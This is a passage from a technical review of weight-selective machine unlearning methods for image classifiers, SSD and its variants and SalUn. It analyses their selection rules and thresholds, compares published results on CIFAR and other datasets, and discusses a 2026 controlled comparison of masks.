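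The last change is for convenience. Importance to the retain set would have to be recalculated for every deletion request, so Foster and colleagues use importance to the full training data, which they calculate once and store. The final rule, with F for the forget set and D for the full data, is:

if I_F,i > α · I_D,i, replace θ_i with β_i · θ_i, where β_i = min(λ · I_D,i / I_F,i, 1); otherwise leave θ_i unchanged.

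α controls which weights are selected, and λ controls how much they shrink. Foster and colleagues use α = 10 and λ = 1 for ResNet-18 on the CIFAR data sets. Three invented weights illustrate the effect.

| Full-data importance | Forget-set importance | Ratio | Selected? | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 25 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.21 | 10.5 | Yes | about 0.095 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 | No | no change |

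The weights in the top and bottom rows are equally important to the forget set. If both start at 0.8, the top one shrinks to 0.032 and the bottom one stays at 0.8, because the bottom one is more important to the rest of the data. Squaring the gradient discards its sign, so the rule can only move a weight towards zero, even if moving it the other way would raise the forget loss.

### Two consequences of the rule

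Neither of the following derivations comes from Foster and colleagues' paper.

SSD selects a weight only if I_F > α · I_D, so for every selected weight I_D / I_F < 1/α and β < λ/α. With α = 10 and λ = 1, each selected weight loses more than 90% of its value. For face photographs, Foster and colleagues use α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which leaves less than 0.2% of the value. SSD is therefore much closer to pruning than the word "dampening" suggests. With the first settings, a weight just below the threshold keeps its full value while one just above it keeps less than a tenth, so most of the abrupt jump that the second repair was meant to remove remains.

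Which weights SSD selects seems to matter more than how far it shrinks them, unless it sets them to zero. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) tested this in *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, which introduces an extension called adaptive SSD. They varied both settings while removing the rocket class of CIFAR-100 and found that λ had little effect on retained accuracy or the membership score, except that λ = 0, or pure pruning, lowered accuracy significantly. They suggest that a weight set to zero can act like a dead neuron, although a tiny positive λ would also leave the weight close to zero.

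The other consequence concerns large forget sets. Suppose that the program squares gradients image by image and that the forget set is a share p of the training data. Full-data importance is then a weighted average of importance to the forget set and to the retain set:

I_D = p · I_F + (1 − p) · I_R ≥ p · I_F.

The ratio I_F / I_D therefore cannot exceed 1/p, and it reaches that value only if the retain set does not depend on the weight. With α = 10, SSD selects no weights once the forget set makes up 10% of the data, which is exactly the share of a single class in CIFAR-10. Foster and colleagues did not test SSD on forgetting a whole CIFAR-10 class. They removed whole classes from datasets with more classes, and only 100 random images from CIFAR-10.

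The threshold becomes stricter well before this point. Rearranging the selection rule gives

I_F / I_R > α(1 − p) / (1 − αp).

When the forget set is one class of CIFAR-100, or 1% of the data, SSD shrinks a weight only if it is at least 11 times as important to the forget set as to the retain set. This threshold rises to 19 times when the forget set is one of the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-20, or 5% of the data, and to 91 times when the forget set is 9% of the data.

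Foster and colleagues argue that full-data and retain-set importance are nearly identical when the forget set is small. This is true of most weights but not of the most specialised ones, which SSD is designed to find. If a weight has no importance for the retain set, its full-data importance is still p · I_F, so β is λp instead of zero. When SSD removes a class of CIFAR-20 with the default settings, every selected weight therefore keeps between 5% and 10% of its value.

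These limits don't apply to the original code because it averages gradients within a batch before squaring them. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 1 for every forget image and 0 for every retained image, and a tenth of each mixed batch comes from the forget set. If gradients are squared image by image, the full-data importance is 0.1 and the forget-set importance is 1, so the ratio is 10 and SSD does not select the weight. If they are averaged within each batch first, the full-data importance is 0.1² = 0.01 and the forget-set importance is still 1, so the ratio is 100 and SSD selects the weight. The same α can therefore be a much looser threshold in one program than in another.

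Lanyon and colleagues changed the code to square gradients image by image, kept α = 10 and λ = 1, and removed whole classes from 75 separately trained ResNet-18 models per data set. With the original code, forget accuracy hardly differed between models. With the corrected code, its average variance was 455, or a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Some models must have kept much of the class, as expected with a stricter threshold. Lanyon and colleagues note that α needs retuning for the corrected version.

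*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses the default values, the tenfold threshold and λ = 1, with squared gradients for individual records. It removes one record at a time, so p is tiny and the 1/p limit has no practical effect.

### What the original tests found

Foster and colleagues searched for settings on only two classes, rocket and a group of vehicles, and then used those settings more widely. To forget the rocket class of CIFAR-100, SSD changed 1.7% of ResNet-18's weights. The next table compares SSD with Fisher Forgetting on four tasks. The first four numeric columns show retained accuracies in percent, and the last three show run times in seconds.

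| Forget set | Original model | Retrained reference | Fisher Forgetting | SSD | Time: retraining | Time: Fisher Forgetting | Time: SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket class, CIFAR-100 | 76.27 | 72.83 | 1.18 | 74.54 | 1,805 | 28,744 | 120 |
| Vehicle class, CIFAR-20 | 82.69 | 82.11 | 5.76 | 82.97 | 441 | 5,871 | 122 |
| Rockets within a vehicle class, CIFAR-20 | 82.54 | 81.54 | 5.20 | 82.43 | 453 | 6,154 | 121 |
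| 100 random images, CIFAR-10 | 90.71 | 91.45 | 12.74 | 88.68 | 308 | 3,225 | 121 |

Fisher Forgetting reduced the models' accuracy to roughly chance and took at least about ten times as long as retraining. Its run time grew almost in proportion to the number of classes, as expected if the code calculates a gradient for every possible label. SSD's 120 seconds include loading and evaluating the model. The retained accuracies are well below 100%, probably because the code measures them on unseen images of the retained classes, as Lanyon and colleagues do with code based on it.

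SSD also did well against methods that retrain on the retain set. On the rocket class, SSD reduced forget accuracy from 80.90% to zero, and its membership score was 2.20%, close to the reference's 1.04%. Random labelling had a retained accuracy of 73.34% and a membership score of 29.56%. Bad Teacher matched SSD's retained accuracy almost exactly and had a membership score of zero. Foster and colleagues did not include SCRUB in the comparison.

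The settings did not transfer to every class. When SSD removed the class "baby" from CIFAR-100 with the same α, ResNet-18's accuracy on the retained data fell from 76.38% to 44.05%. When SSD removed lamps from a vision transformer, a larger network of a different design, it forgot too little, and the model still classified 36.89% of the lamp images correctly. SSD can also forget too much when it removes only part of a class. In CIFAR-20, babies belong to the broad class "people", and a retrained model still assigns 80.03% of them to that class, compared with 8.85% after SSD.

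Most of these results come from a single trained model. Foster and colleagues reported no spread for the class removals because they regarded SSD as deterministic. But the result can change with the starting model. Lanyon and colleagues found that when the original code was used to remove whole classes, the variance in retained accuracy between starting models averaged 120, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 11 points. This variance differed greatly between classes.

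SSD's results were weaker and more variable when the forget set was 100 random CIFAR-10 images. Retained accuracy averaged 88.68%, with a standard deviation of 3.36 points, compared with 0.11 for the reference. Forget accuracy was 93.61%, close to the reference's 94.10%, but the original model was already close, at 95.30%.

Foster and colleagues define success as matching the reference's membership score. On that measure, leaving ResNet-18 unchanged would have worked as well as SSD. The reference scored 74.22%, and the original model (75.78%) and SSD (72.65%) were each about 1.6 points away. On the vision transformer, SSD was 6.2 points from the reference and the original model only 1.0. This task is a weak test of SSD's ability to forget, but it shows that the edit can harm a model that needed almost no change.

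### LFSSD: importance without labels

Fisher importance requires the correct label of every image. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) introduces loss-free SSD (LFSSD), which replaces it with a measure that needs no labels. For each image, LFSSD adds up the squares of the model's outputs and takes the gradient of this sum with respect to each weight. It then averages the absolute values of the gradients over the data set. A weight is important if changing it slightly would change the size of the outputs. LFSSD selects and shrinks weights by the same rules as SSD.

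The variant is useful when an owner has a collection of copyrighted images to remove but no labels for them. It also performed at least as well as SSD on several tasks. For the rocket class, retained accuracy was 75.67%, about one point higher than with SSD, and forget accuracy was again zero. For lamps within a broad class of CIFAR-20, forget accuracy was 7.29% with LFSSD, zero with SSD and 22.95% for the reference, so LFSSD still over-forgot, but less than SSD did. In Lanyon and colleagues' whole-class tests with the original code, LFSSD's retained accuracy had a variance of 10.8 between starting models, less than a tenth of SSD's.

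LFSSD still depends on α. On the rocket class, α = 1 reduced retained accuracy to 16.87%. Values from 5 to 25 kept it between 74.72% and 76.10% and removed the class completely. At α = 50, the model still classified 71.88% of the rockets correctly. The 1/p argument may explain the result at α = 50, since it also holds for averages of absolute gradients. If the program processes images one at a time, a weight would have to be 99 times as important to the rockets as to the retain set for LFSSD to shrink it at this setting.

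### Setting α and λ automatically

Schoepf and colleagues describe a plateau of suitable α values for each task. SSD damages the model if α is below the plateau and changes too little if α is above it. The plateau ran from about 10 to 80 when SSD removed the rocket class from CIFAR-100, and from 5 to 25 when it removed the same pictures from CIFAR-20, where they are part of a broader class. The default of 10 is at the lower edge of the CIFAR-100 plateau, so if the plateau starts slightly higher for another class, the default could cause damage like that seen with "baby".

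Adaptive SSD fixes λ at 1 and derives α from the size of the forget set. It ranks the weights by how much more they matter to the forget set than to the full data and selects the top log(1 + 100p) percent, where p is the forget set's fraction of the data. With a natural logarithm, this is 0.69% of the weights when the forget set is 1% of the data and 2.4% when it is 10%. The share grows slowly because Schoepf and colleagues assume that similar images are partly stored in the same weights. This rule always selects some weights, whereas a fixed α can select none when the forget set is large. The drawback is that it selects weights even when none is specialised to the forget set.

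The adaptive version avoided SSD's worst failure, keeping retained accuracy at 76.10% after removing "baby", compared with 44.05% for ordinary SSD. After it removed 100 random images, retained accuracy was 90.67% with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, but forget accuracy stayed at 95.30%, so the edit seems to have done almost nothing. On parts of classes, it forgot too much. ResNet-18's forget accuracy on sea pictures fell to 34.20%, compared with 75.35% after ordinary SSD and 91.47% for the reference. Measured against the reference, this is worse over-forgetting, although Schoepf and colleagues call it stronger unlearning.

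Later work tries to improve the importance estimates. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) argue that SSD's damage comes largely from weights whose full-data importance appears to be almost zero. Dividing by such a small number produces a very large ratio, so a slight error in the estimate can lead SSD to shrink a weight that the model needs. *Potion* modifies LFSSD by using the length of the output vector instead of its square. The gradient of the squared length contains the length as an extra factor, which gives more weight to images with large outputs. Removing that factor makes extreme importance values rarer. *Potion* also adds a search for α and λ that uses accuracy on the known forget examples to decide when the model has forgotten enough. Together, these changes reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41% in tests on poisoned data.

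*FiCABU* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adapts SSD to small devices. They found that the weights SSD selects are concentrated in the later layers, apart from the small final classifier, so they edit the network from the output backwards and stop when forget accuracy falls to the level of guessing. That target is suitable only when the forget set is a whole class. On most classes of CIFAR-20, this procedure reduced computation by an average of 87.5% for ResNet-18 and raised retained accuracy from 92.28% to 93.07%. Retained accuracy was 96.95% before unlearning, so most of the damage remained. They also multiply α and λ by a factor that is smaller in later layers, which makes the edits there stronger.

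### What skipping the repair saves and costs

Because SSD has no repair steps, the model's owner can store one importance value per weight instead of keeping the training data. Each new request then requires only gradients on the forget set. In Foster and colleagues' test, storing these values cut SSD's computing time by about 84%. Avoiding repair also helps when the retain set contains undiscovered poisoned examples, which a repair step could teach the model again.

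However, the stored values were calculated partly from the forget set, and SSD does not update them after a deletion. Foster and colleagues expect this to do little harm to accuracy, because at worst SSD would unnecessarily protect weights it has already shrunk. They do not examine whether someone with access to the values could learn anything about the deleted examples.

A more serious problem is that any damage stays in the model. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that SSD can process only a limited number of requests before performance on the retain set starts to fall. A single large request can have the same effect. Schoepf and colleagues trained networks to predict whether orders would arrive early, on time or late, with some of the training examples mislabeled, then used Adaptive SSD to unlearn those examples. With 5% wrong labels, unlearning raised the largest network's test accuracy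 from 86.39% to 86.86%, but with 10%, accuracy fell from 86.56% to 82.53%. Schoepf and colleagues attribute such drops to the large number of changes and the lack of a repair step. The two smaller networks' accuracy changed by little more than a tenth of a percentage point at 10%, so the size of the forget set was not the only cause.

Discarding the data also makes it harder to choose α. An owner who keeps no labelled examples cannot tell whether an edit has reduced retained accuracy from 76% to 74% or to 44%. A small validation set would reveal the damage, and the owner could then go back to the original weights and try a larger α. Without the retain set, however, the owner could not recover the lost performance by further training.

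## SalUn: updating only the weights with large forget-set gradients

SalUn selects weights, as SSD does, but then trains them on both the forget set and the retain set. The name comes from saliency maps, which explain an image classifier's answer by marking the pixels that affect it most. Fan and colleagues apply this idea to weights. They assume that parts of a network can, to some extent, change separately, so that unlearning can focus on the parts that matter most to the forget set.

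### The mask and the training objective

SalUn first runs the original model on the forget set and calculates the gradient of the average loss, using the correct labels. No weight changes at this stage. If g_i is the gradient for weight i, the saliency mask is

m_i = 1 if |g_i| ≥ γ, and m_i = 0 otherwise,

where γ is Fan and colleagues' threshold. Weights with a mask value of 1 may change during unlearning, and the others keep their original values. By default γ is the median, which leaves half the weights free. The paper calls this the median of the gradient vector, but it must mean the median of the absolute values. Signed gradients have a median near zero, so almost every weight would pass.

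SalUn then trains the free weights to minimise

(average label loss on the forget set, with random wrong labels) + α · (average label loss on the retain set, with correct labels),

where Fan and colleagues' α sets the strength of the protective term. In their pseudocode, each forget image receives its wrong label before training starts. The program mixes these images with the retain set, goes through the data in batches and multiplies each gradient by the mask before it takes a step.

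For example, a network might have four weights with absolute forget-set gradients of 0.40, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, so the median is 0.25. The training gradient is the gradient of the objective above for one batch, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Weight | Original value | Forget-set gradient | Mask | Training gradient | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.30 |
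| 3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.60 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.13 |

Weight 2 has the largest training gradient but stays where it is, because SalUn fixed the mask before training and never revises it.

Training lasts ten epochs. Forgetting a tenth of CIFAR-10 took 2.66 minutes with the mask and 2.64 without it, so the mask adds almost no time.

### How the selection differs from SSD's

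In Foster and colleagues' rocket test, SSD changed only about 190,000 of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights. SalUn's default mask allows about 5.5 million to change. This is a mild restriction, since that many weights can still alter the network's output for almost any image. SSD also shrinks its selected weights once, by a formula, while SalUn trains its selected weights, which can move in either direction.

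SalUn does not use the retain set to compute the mask. If weight 1 in the example were essential for recognising every retained class, SSD's comparison would probably leave it unchanged, but SalUn would still let it change during unlearning and rely on the retain loss to prevent damage.

The rest of this subsection does not come from Fan and colleagues' paper. Suppose that the forget set is a share p of the training data and that training has reached a point where the average gradient over all the data is zero. For every weight,

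p · g_F + (1 − p) · g_R = 0, so |g_F| = ((1 − p) / p) · |g_R|,

where g_F and g_R are its average gradients on the forget set and the retain set. With p at 10%, the forget-set gradient is nine times the retain-set gradient for every weight. Both gradients then rank the weights in the same order, and a mask built from the retain set would free exactly the same half. Real training stops short of this point, and weight decay shifts it, so the two masks will differ in practice. Still, a large average gradient is weak evidence that a weight is specialised to the forget set. Fisher importance avoids the problem if the program squares each image's gradient before averaging.

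The mask also depends mostly on the forget images the model is least sure about. The gradient of an image's label loss with respect to the correct class's logit is q − 1, where q is the probability the model gives that class. This gradient has size 0.40 for an image with q = 0.60, forty times its size for an image with q = 0.99. Images that the model has memorised thoroughly may therefore have little influence on which weights SalUn updates.

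Even when weights are frozen, the stored averages in batch normalisation layers can change throughout training and affect the outputs. These averages have no gradients for the mask to block, so the program must fix them separately to keep them constant.

### Freezing more weights, or penalising movement instead

Fan and colleagues varied the share of frozen weights on CIFAR-10. The model forgot too little when they froze too many, because few weights could change, and over-forgot when they froze too few, because training on wrong labels then altered too much. The best share of frozen weights rose with the size of the forget set, which they attribute to larger forget sets affecting the model more strongly.

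For its classification results, the SalUn paper searched for the best share of weights to freeze, between 10% and 90%, so freezing half is only a default. It chose the share that brought the unlearned model closest to the retrained reference model. An owner who uses SalUn to avoid retraining has no such reference and must choose the share in some other way.

The soft version of SalUn has no mask. It adds the penalty

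β · Σ_i |θ_i − θ_i^o|

to the objective, where θ_i^o is the original value of weight i and Fan and colleagues' β sets the strength. After each ordinary training step, the program moves every weight back towards its original value by a fixed amount, the step size times β. A weight that is closer than this returns all the way. If the amount is 0.01, a weight that has moved by 0.030 ends up 0.020 from its original value, and one that has moved by 0.004 ends up where it started.

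Under this rule, a weight changes from its original value if the whole objective, including the retain loss, pushes it hard enough. The rule does not select weights by their forget-set gradient in the original model. Fan and colleagues got better results when β started high and fell steadily, which made the restriction strictest early on.

### ℓ1-sparse unlearning

The closest-performing alternative in SalUn's experiments was ℓ1-sparse unlearning, from a team that overlapped with SalUn's. Jia and colleagues fine-tune the model on the retain set and add the penalty γ · Σ_i |θ_i|, where γ is different from SalUn's γ. The penalty resembles the one in SalUn's soft version, but it pulls each weight towards zero instead of its original value.

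The penalty pulls every nonzero weight toward zero equally hard, whatever its size. A weight keeps its value only if shrinking it would raise the retain loss by at least as much as it lowers the penalty. Shrinking a weight that stores information only about the forget set doesn't raise the retain loss, so that weight shrinks away. The method can therefore forget without using the forget set, but it also shrinks weights that are only moderately useful to the retain set.

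Jia and colleagues tested three schedules for γ when removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from ResNet-18. By their figures, the average gap from the reference was 3.33 with a constant γ, 3.16 with a growing one and 1.56 with a falling one. The falling schedule gave a forget error of 5.35%, close to the reference's 5.41%. Its test accuracy was still 3.16 points below the reference's, so most of the remaining gap was collateral damage.

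SalUn grew out of experiments with pruning, which sets weights to zero permanently. Jia and colleagues derive an approximate bound on the distance between the weights after gradient ascent on one example and the retrained weights, and the bound shrinks as more weights are pruned. In their tests, pruning 95% of the weights before fine-tuning raised the forget error for a CIFAR-10 class from 22.53% to 73.64%. But pruning also lowered the retrained reference's test accuracy from 94.83% to 91.80%, and comparing an unlearned model with that sparse reference doesn't count this loss.

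The pattern of zeros can also depend on the deleted data. Jia and colleagues avoided a method that repeatedly trains and prunes, because it relies heavily on the full training set and made unlearning worse. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* confirms that deleted data affect which weights are pruned and proposes "un-pruning" to correct the pattern.

Ignoring the forget set is a handicap when the aim is to stop the model giving certain answers. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, found that ℓ1-sparse unlearning failed to remove biases from networks large enough to memorise their training data. Fan and colleagues objected instead that a suitable pattern of zeros is hard to find and that some users won't accept the loss of performance, so SalUn keeps its frozen weights at their trained values.

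### Forgetting random images from CIFAR-10

The main test used ResNet-18, a randomly chosen forget set and ten trials. These results are for forgetting a tenth of the data and are in percent, with the average gap in percentage points.

| Method | Forget error | Retained accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 5.24 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 0 |
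| SalUn | 2.85 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 1.15 |
| Soft SalUn | 4.19 | 99.74 | 93.44 | 19.49 | 2.19 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 4.19 | 97.74 | 91.59 | 9.84 | 2.26 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 2.70 | 3.78 |
| Random labelling, no mask | 7.61 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 37.36 | 7.15 |

SalUn did best overall and did less damage than ℓ1-sparse unlearning. Its lead over ℓ1-sparse is smaller if the comparison uses Jia and colleagues' own figure of 1.56 for nearly the same task.

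The comparison with unmasked random labelling is more informative, because the mask is supposed to be the only difference. Random labelling already had a retained accuracy of 99.67%, so there was little damage for the mask to prevent. Test accuracy was 1.1 points higher with the mask, but about 96% of the improvement in the average gap came from the membership score. Random labelling probably left most forget images correctly classified but with unusually low confidence, which the membership attack can detect. Here, the mask helped mainly by reducing over-forgetting.

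SalUn may also have forgotten too little. After SalUn, the model still classified 97.15% of the forget images correctly, 3.2 points above its accuracy on unseen images. For the reference model, the difference was only 0.5 points.

The picture changes as the forget set grows.

| Share forgotten | SalUn: average gap | Random labelling: average gap | SalUn: retained accuracy | Soft SalUn: retained accuracy | Random labelling: retained accuracy |
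|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 | 7.15 | 99.62 | 99.74 | 99.67 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 4.65 | 98.61 | 99.66 | 99.60 |
| 30% | 1.76 | 4.70 | 95.91 | 99.42 | 99.36 |
| 40% | 2.78 | 5.54 | 95.01 | 99.65 | 99.61 |
| 50% | 2.65 | 6.65 | 94.28 | 99.62 | 99.55 |

SalUn's average gap from retraining stays well below random labelling's, but its accuracy on retained data drops by more than five points, while random labelling's barely changes. With half the data to forget, SalUn misclassified about one retained image in 17, compared with one in 220 for random labelling, and its test accuracy was about two points lower. The paper's abstract reports a gap of 0.2% from retraining on CIFAR-10. This seems to be the 0.16-point difference in forget error in the same experiment, which doesn't include the lost accuracy on retained and test images.

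Soft SalUn protected the retain set almost perfectly at every size. Its weakness was over-forgetting, with a membership score of 31.50% at the largest size, compared with the reference's 19.29%. Fan and colleagues chose the hard mask as their default because they found the soft version did no better, but on VGG-16 the soft version had the smaller average gap at all five forget-set sizes, for example 0.94 against 1.29 at 10%.

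### Adding the mask to other methods

Fan and colleagues also added the mask to fine-tuning, gradient ascent and influence unlearning. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the forget set and makes that change in one step. Each table cell gives the result without the mask, then with it.

| Base method | Share forgotten | Average gap | Forget error | Retained accuracy | Test accuracy |
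|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10% | 3.78 → 2.37 | 0.63 → 5.33 | 99.88 → 96.06 | 94.06 → 89.89 |
| Fine-tuning | 50% | 6.79 → 3.99 | 0.44 → 10.09 | 99.96 → 93.82 | 94.23 → 86.56 |
| Random labelling | 10% | 7.15 → 1.15 | 7.61 → 2.85 | 99.67 → 99.62 | 92.83 → 93.93 |
| Random labelling | 50% | 6.65 → 2.65 | 4.80 → 7.75 | 99.55 → 94.28 | 91.31 → 89.29 |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 4.12 → 4.06 | 0.69 → 0.84 | 99.50 → 99.44 | 94.01 → 94.24 |
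| Gradient ascent | 50% | 7.15 → 5.16 | 0.40 → 6.55 | 99.61 → 93.81 | 94.34 → 88.54 |
| Influence unlearning | 10% | 4.06 → 3.57 | 1.07 → 5.38 | 99.20 → 94.92 | 93.20 → 88.67 |
| Influence unlearning | 50% | 5.36 → 4.94 | 3.97 → 5.94 | 96.21 → 94.61 | 90.00 → 88.38 |

The mask brings forgetting closer to the reference but usually increases collateral damage. It narrows the average gap in all eight comparisons. Retained accuracy also falls in all eight, by more than a point in six, and test accuracy rises in only two. When the forget set is half the data, the reference's test accuracy is only 91.72%, and all four masked versions score below that.

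The mask may not be responsible for all of the better forgetting. Fine-tuning trains only on the retain set, so freezing half the weights at the same learning rate should make it change the model less. Instead, the masked version forgot far more and lost almost four points of retained accuracy at 10%. The most likely explanation is that it took larger steps, since the team searched over learning rates. Jia and colleagues' unmasked fine-tuning supports this, with a forget error of 6.83%, a retained accuracy of 96.61% and an average gap of 2.74 on nearly the same task. Those figures are much closer to Fan and colleagues' masked result than to their unmasked one, so better tuning could account for most of the apparent gain from the mask.

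SalUn also had an extra setting to tune, the share of frozen weights. The classifier experiments include no random mask of equal size, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right weights and how much from freezing any half of them.

In the paper's own version of this comparison, the row for random labelling at 50% mistakenly repeats the 10% row, with a forget error of 7.61% and a membership score of 37.36%. The table above uses the figures from the main results instead. The error makes SalUn look worse by comparison, because it puts random labelling's average gap at 4.95 instead of 6.65. In the results for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, influence unlearning and ℓ1-sparse also have identical figures at 10%, as do gradient ascent and influence unlearning at 30%. At least some of these rows are probably copying errors.

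### Whole classes, harder data and repeated deletions

When Fan and colleagues removed a whole class of CIFAR-10, SalUn and ℓ1-sparse unlearning tied with an average gap of 0.56 from the reference model, but SalUn clearly did less collateral damage. ℓ1-sparse lost 2.08 points of accuracy on the retained data, while SalUn lost only 0.07. Nearly all of SalUn's gap came from its test accuracy of 94.56%, which was above the reference's 92.47%.

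The reference may also have been unusually weak. Jia and colleagues' retrained models averaged 94.83% across the ten classes. Measured against that average, SalUn's average gap would be about 0.1 and ℓ1-sparse's about 1.2. The choice of class could explain part of the difference.

Random labelling without the mask protected the remaining classes just as well. The mask again improved forgetting, raising the forget error from 89.33% to 99.91%.

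Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger pictures, was harder. After SalUn removed a random tenth of the data, its average gap was 6.10, compared with 15.46 for ℓ1-sparse, the only other approximate method in this test. SalUn's forget error was 27.78%, closer to the reference's 36.40% than ℓ1-sparse's 15.19%. But ℓ1-sparse preserved more accuracy, with 98.61% on the retained data and 61.78% on the test data, compared with 97.20% and 59.70% for SalUn.

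The largest loss of retained accuracy at this forget-set size was on Swin-T, a transformer-based image classifier. With a random tenth of CIFAR-10 to forget, retained accuracy was 86.27% with the mask and 98.23% without it, but test accuracy was slightly higher with the mask, at 78.74%. SalUn seems to have reduced the network's memorisation of its training images in general, not just those in the forget set. Its average gap from the reference was still smaller, at 4.07 compared with 4.99 without the mask, because its forget error and membership score were much closer to the reference's.

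SalUn did well when data was deleted in stages. Fan and colleagues removed a tenth of CIFAR-10 five times, and the average gap stayed between 1.44 and 1.75. After the fifth deletion, retained accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 92.86%, both much better than after removing half the data at once. However, each round's forget set covered only a tenth of the data, so the forget errors may not show whether the earlier deletions lasted. In the last round, the forget error was 4.42%, compared with 7.91% for the reference.

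Fine-tuning was the only baseline in this experiment, and it performed worse than it should have. Its average gap after the first deletion was 6.70, compared with 3.78 on the same task in the main results.

### No direct comparison with SCRUB or SSD

None of the three original papers compares its method with either of the other two. Kurmanji and colleagues could not have done so, because they posted SCRUB in February 2023, six months before SSD and eight months before SalUn. Foster and colleagues compared SSD with Fisher Forgetting, fine-tuning, Bad Teacher, random labelling and UNSIR, which trains the model on noise designed to maximise its error and then repairs the model. Fan and colleagues compared SalUn with seven methods for classifiers, but not with SCRUB or SSD.

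Comparing the published numbers cannot fill this gap, because the original models, forget sets and membership scores all differ. Alon and Dar later tested SCRUB and SalUn in the same study, along with random labelling and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, but not SSD. They tuned each method separately for every network width. On ResNets they tried 100 combinations of settings for SCRUB, 25 for ℓ1-sparse, 18 for SalUn and 5 for random labelling.

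## Controlled tests of whether the choice of weights matters

SalUn combines a wrong-label loss, a retain loss, a training schedule and a mask. When it beats gradient ascent or ℓ1-sparse unlearning, any of these parts could be responsible, because those methods use different losses as well as updating different weights. Measuring the mask's contribution requires changing only the mask.

### What a matched comparison holds fixed

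Every condition should start from the same trained model and use the same forget set, loss, optimiser, learning rate and number of updates. Each should also get the same amount of tuning, since a search over learning rates can produce gains that are wrongly attributed to the mask. The most useful control is a random mask that lets the same number of weights change, because removing the mask alters both how many weights can change and which ones. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), a study of language models, used the same number of parameters in its random selections as in its deliberate ones.

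The test also has to ensure that frozen weights don't change. An optimiser with momentum can keep moving a weight after its gradient has become zero, and weight decay shrinks weights regardless of the mask.

Equal learning rates do not guarantee that two masks lead to the same amount of change in the model. A saliency mask allows updates to the weights with the largest forget-set gradients, so the model will probably forget faster at first than with a random mask. Comparing the masks at a single stopping point can make this faster forgetting look like a better trade-off between forgetting and damage.

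### Four masks with one objective

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, published by Habbati, Merlo and colleagues in July 2026, isolates the effect of SalUn's mask. They removed ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten of CIFAR-100 from ResNet-18, one class at a time, with three random seeds each. They compared SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size, no mask, and a Fisher mask, which allows updates only to the half of the weights with the highest Fisher importance to the forget set. All four conditions used the same loss and ran for ten epochs at SalUn's published learning rate. At every step, they reset frozen weights to their original values and cleared those weights' momentum.

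Forget accuracy fell to zero whether the team used the saliency mask, the random mask or no mask, so they looked for differences inside the network. One test was prototype recovery. An attacker averages the internal features of five images from the forgotten class to form a prototype, then checks how many other images of that class lie closer to it than to the prototypes of other classes. This requires no training and far fewer examples than a linear probe.

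| Condition | CIFAR-10: prototype recovery (%) | CIFAR-100: prototype recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Saliency mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Fisher mask | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| Retrained reference | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of mask made almost no difference, and every edited model was about 52 points above the reference. The mask also made little difference in tests with linear probes. The probe recognised 98.0% of the forgotten class with SalUn's saliency mask and within 0.2 points of that with the other masks, compared with 91.8% for the reference.

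An ordinary significance test that finds no difference does not establish that two masks do equally well, because noisy data can hide a real difference. Habbati and colleagues therefore used equivalence tests with a margin of five percentage points, chosen in advance because results varied by three to four points between seeds. If a test rejects both the hypothesis that one mask is better by at least five points and the hypothesis that it is worse by at least five points, the true difference probably lies within the margin. The per-class results in the appendix give a 90% confidence interval of about −1.7 to +0.5 points for the saliency mask minus the random mask. All pairs of masks passed on CIFAR-10, for both prototype recovery and the probe.

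The equivalence is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because unlearning barely changed prototype recovery on CIFAR-10 from the original model's 94.3% under any mask. The test therefore compares masks that all failed to erase the class. Training length may also explain some of the distance from the reference. The original models trained for 182 epochs and the retrained ones for only 40, and longer training may pull each class into a tighter group.

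### The wrong labels were probably not random

The team also recorded which class the edited models assigned to the forgotten images. On CIFAR-10, the most common class was always the same with the saliency mask, the random mask and no mask. The models most often labelled aeroplanes as automobiles, automobiles as birds, and birds as cats. Habbati and colleagues attribute this consistency to the geometry of the learned features.

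A simpler explanation for the pattern is that the program gave every forget image the same wrong label. This is probably what happened, because the answers follow the order of the classes, which random labels would not produce. Each of the ten answers is the next class in CIFAR-10's standard numbering, and the last class, truck, wraps round to aeroplane. On CIFAR-100, the three conditions agreed for six classes, and each time the answer was the next class in alphabetical order. For example, pears were classified as pickup trucks and tanks as telephones.

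The comparison between masks is still fair because they all used this loss, but the loss differs slightly from SalUn's. With a single wrong label, the network can keep the forgotten images grouped together and assign the whole group to another class. This may have helped keep prototype recovery high under every mask.

### Gradient energy and overlap between masks

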